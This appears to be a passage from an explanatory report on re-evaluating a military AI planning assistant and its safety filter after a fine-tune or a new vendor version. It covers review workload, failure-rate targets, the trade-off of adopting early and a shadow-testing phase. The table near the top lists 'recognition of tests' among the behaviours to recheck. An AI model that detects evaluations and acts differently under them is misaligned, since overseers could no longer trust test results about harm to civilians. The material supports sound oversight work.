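| A fine-tune on supply orders | Tasks, scoring rules, checks of the filter's code, and the old version as a working baseline | Harmful recommendations on all kinds of task and in every language used; the judge's errors; how well the filter catches the new model's bad plans |
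| A new vendor version | Tasks and scoring rules, if the vendor has not trained on them; checks of the filter's code | Everything listed for the fine-tune, plus output format, obedience to the system prompt, recognition of tests, officers' review and the mix of tasks |

The filter is the easiest of the three to retest because the team can run its 3,000 saved drafts through it without using the language model. This works only if the team kept what the assistant wrote before filtering. If the old filter had blocked 12 harmful drafts during the test and the team had saved only the final plans, the team could not tell whether a looser filter would let some of those 12 through. Reynolds similarly points out that averages in published benchmarks can discard details that a later user needs.

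After the fine-tune, the filter is, in the audit's terms, an unchanged object under changed conditions. The evidence that its code does what its programmers intended is still valid, but the team has to collect new evidence that the filter catches most harmful plans.

A new vendor version can also change how people use the assistant. If it is much better at complex operations, officers may start giving it tasks they used to do themselves. The old test set would then no longer match the operational profile, even though the headquarters' mission had not changed. The team can keep the old tasks to compare the two versions, but it should add recent requests before estimating a failure rate. It should also withhold some tasks from the vendor so that later versions cannot be trained on them.

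### The cost of 30 days

Most of the work of a first test may be reusable. Suppose the headquarters spent four months on the first test, three of them writing tasks and agreeing on what counts as harmful. For the next version, it would only have to run the tasks and review the plans. If each plan takes half an hour to review, the 2,995 plans needed for a target of 1 in 1,000 take about 1,500 hours. Twelve reviewers, each reviewing for six hours a day, would finish in 21 working days, or roughly 30 calendar days.

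A fresh test at that level can therefore just fit within the 30-day aim, but reviewers would have to repeat the work for every release. A target of 1 in 10,000 would require about 120 reviewers. An automated judge would be far cheaper, though people would still have to measure how many harmful plans it missed.

Hegseth's argument for speed deserves weight, because keeping an old model is also risky. The old model makes mistakes that a new one might avoid, an adversary may already have a better one, and the vendor may withdraw the old version with only 60 days' notice. Suppose the old assistant fails once in 1,000 plans, and the update has an 80% chance of halving that rate and a 20% chance of raising it to 1 in 300. Switching at once gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 940, only slightly worse than the old version's. If the new model also produced much better plans, an immediate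 switch could be the right decision.

Even so, a short delay could help considerably. If the team switched only after 898 clean episodes, which the same twelve reviewers could check in a little over six working days, the expected rate would fall to about 1 in 1,800. However, a version with half the old failure rate would have a 36% chance of failing this test. The result also depends on the assumed 20%, but it shows that the team has a middle option between switching immediately and waiting four months.

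The memo favours learning from use in the field, with feedback "within days not years". Reynolds objects that when the stakes are high, learning from real consequences only shifts the burden of uncertainty onto the people who suffer them. A *shadow phase* avoids much of this conflict. The new version receives the same requests as the old one, but officers act only on the old version's plans while reviewers assess both. A headquarters that handles 100 requests a day would collect 3,000 realistic episodes in 30 days, although requests from the same operation would not be fully independent. At ten a day it would collect 300, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

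The smaller headquarters could use the new version for supply planning on day 30 and keep the old one for strikes until it had more evidence. It would be using the latest model within the memo's deadline, and would have to justify the delay only for the tasks where a mistake could kill civilians.
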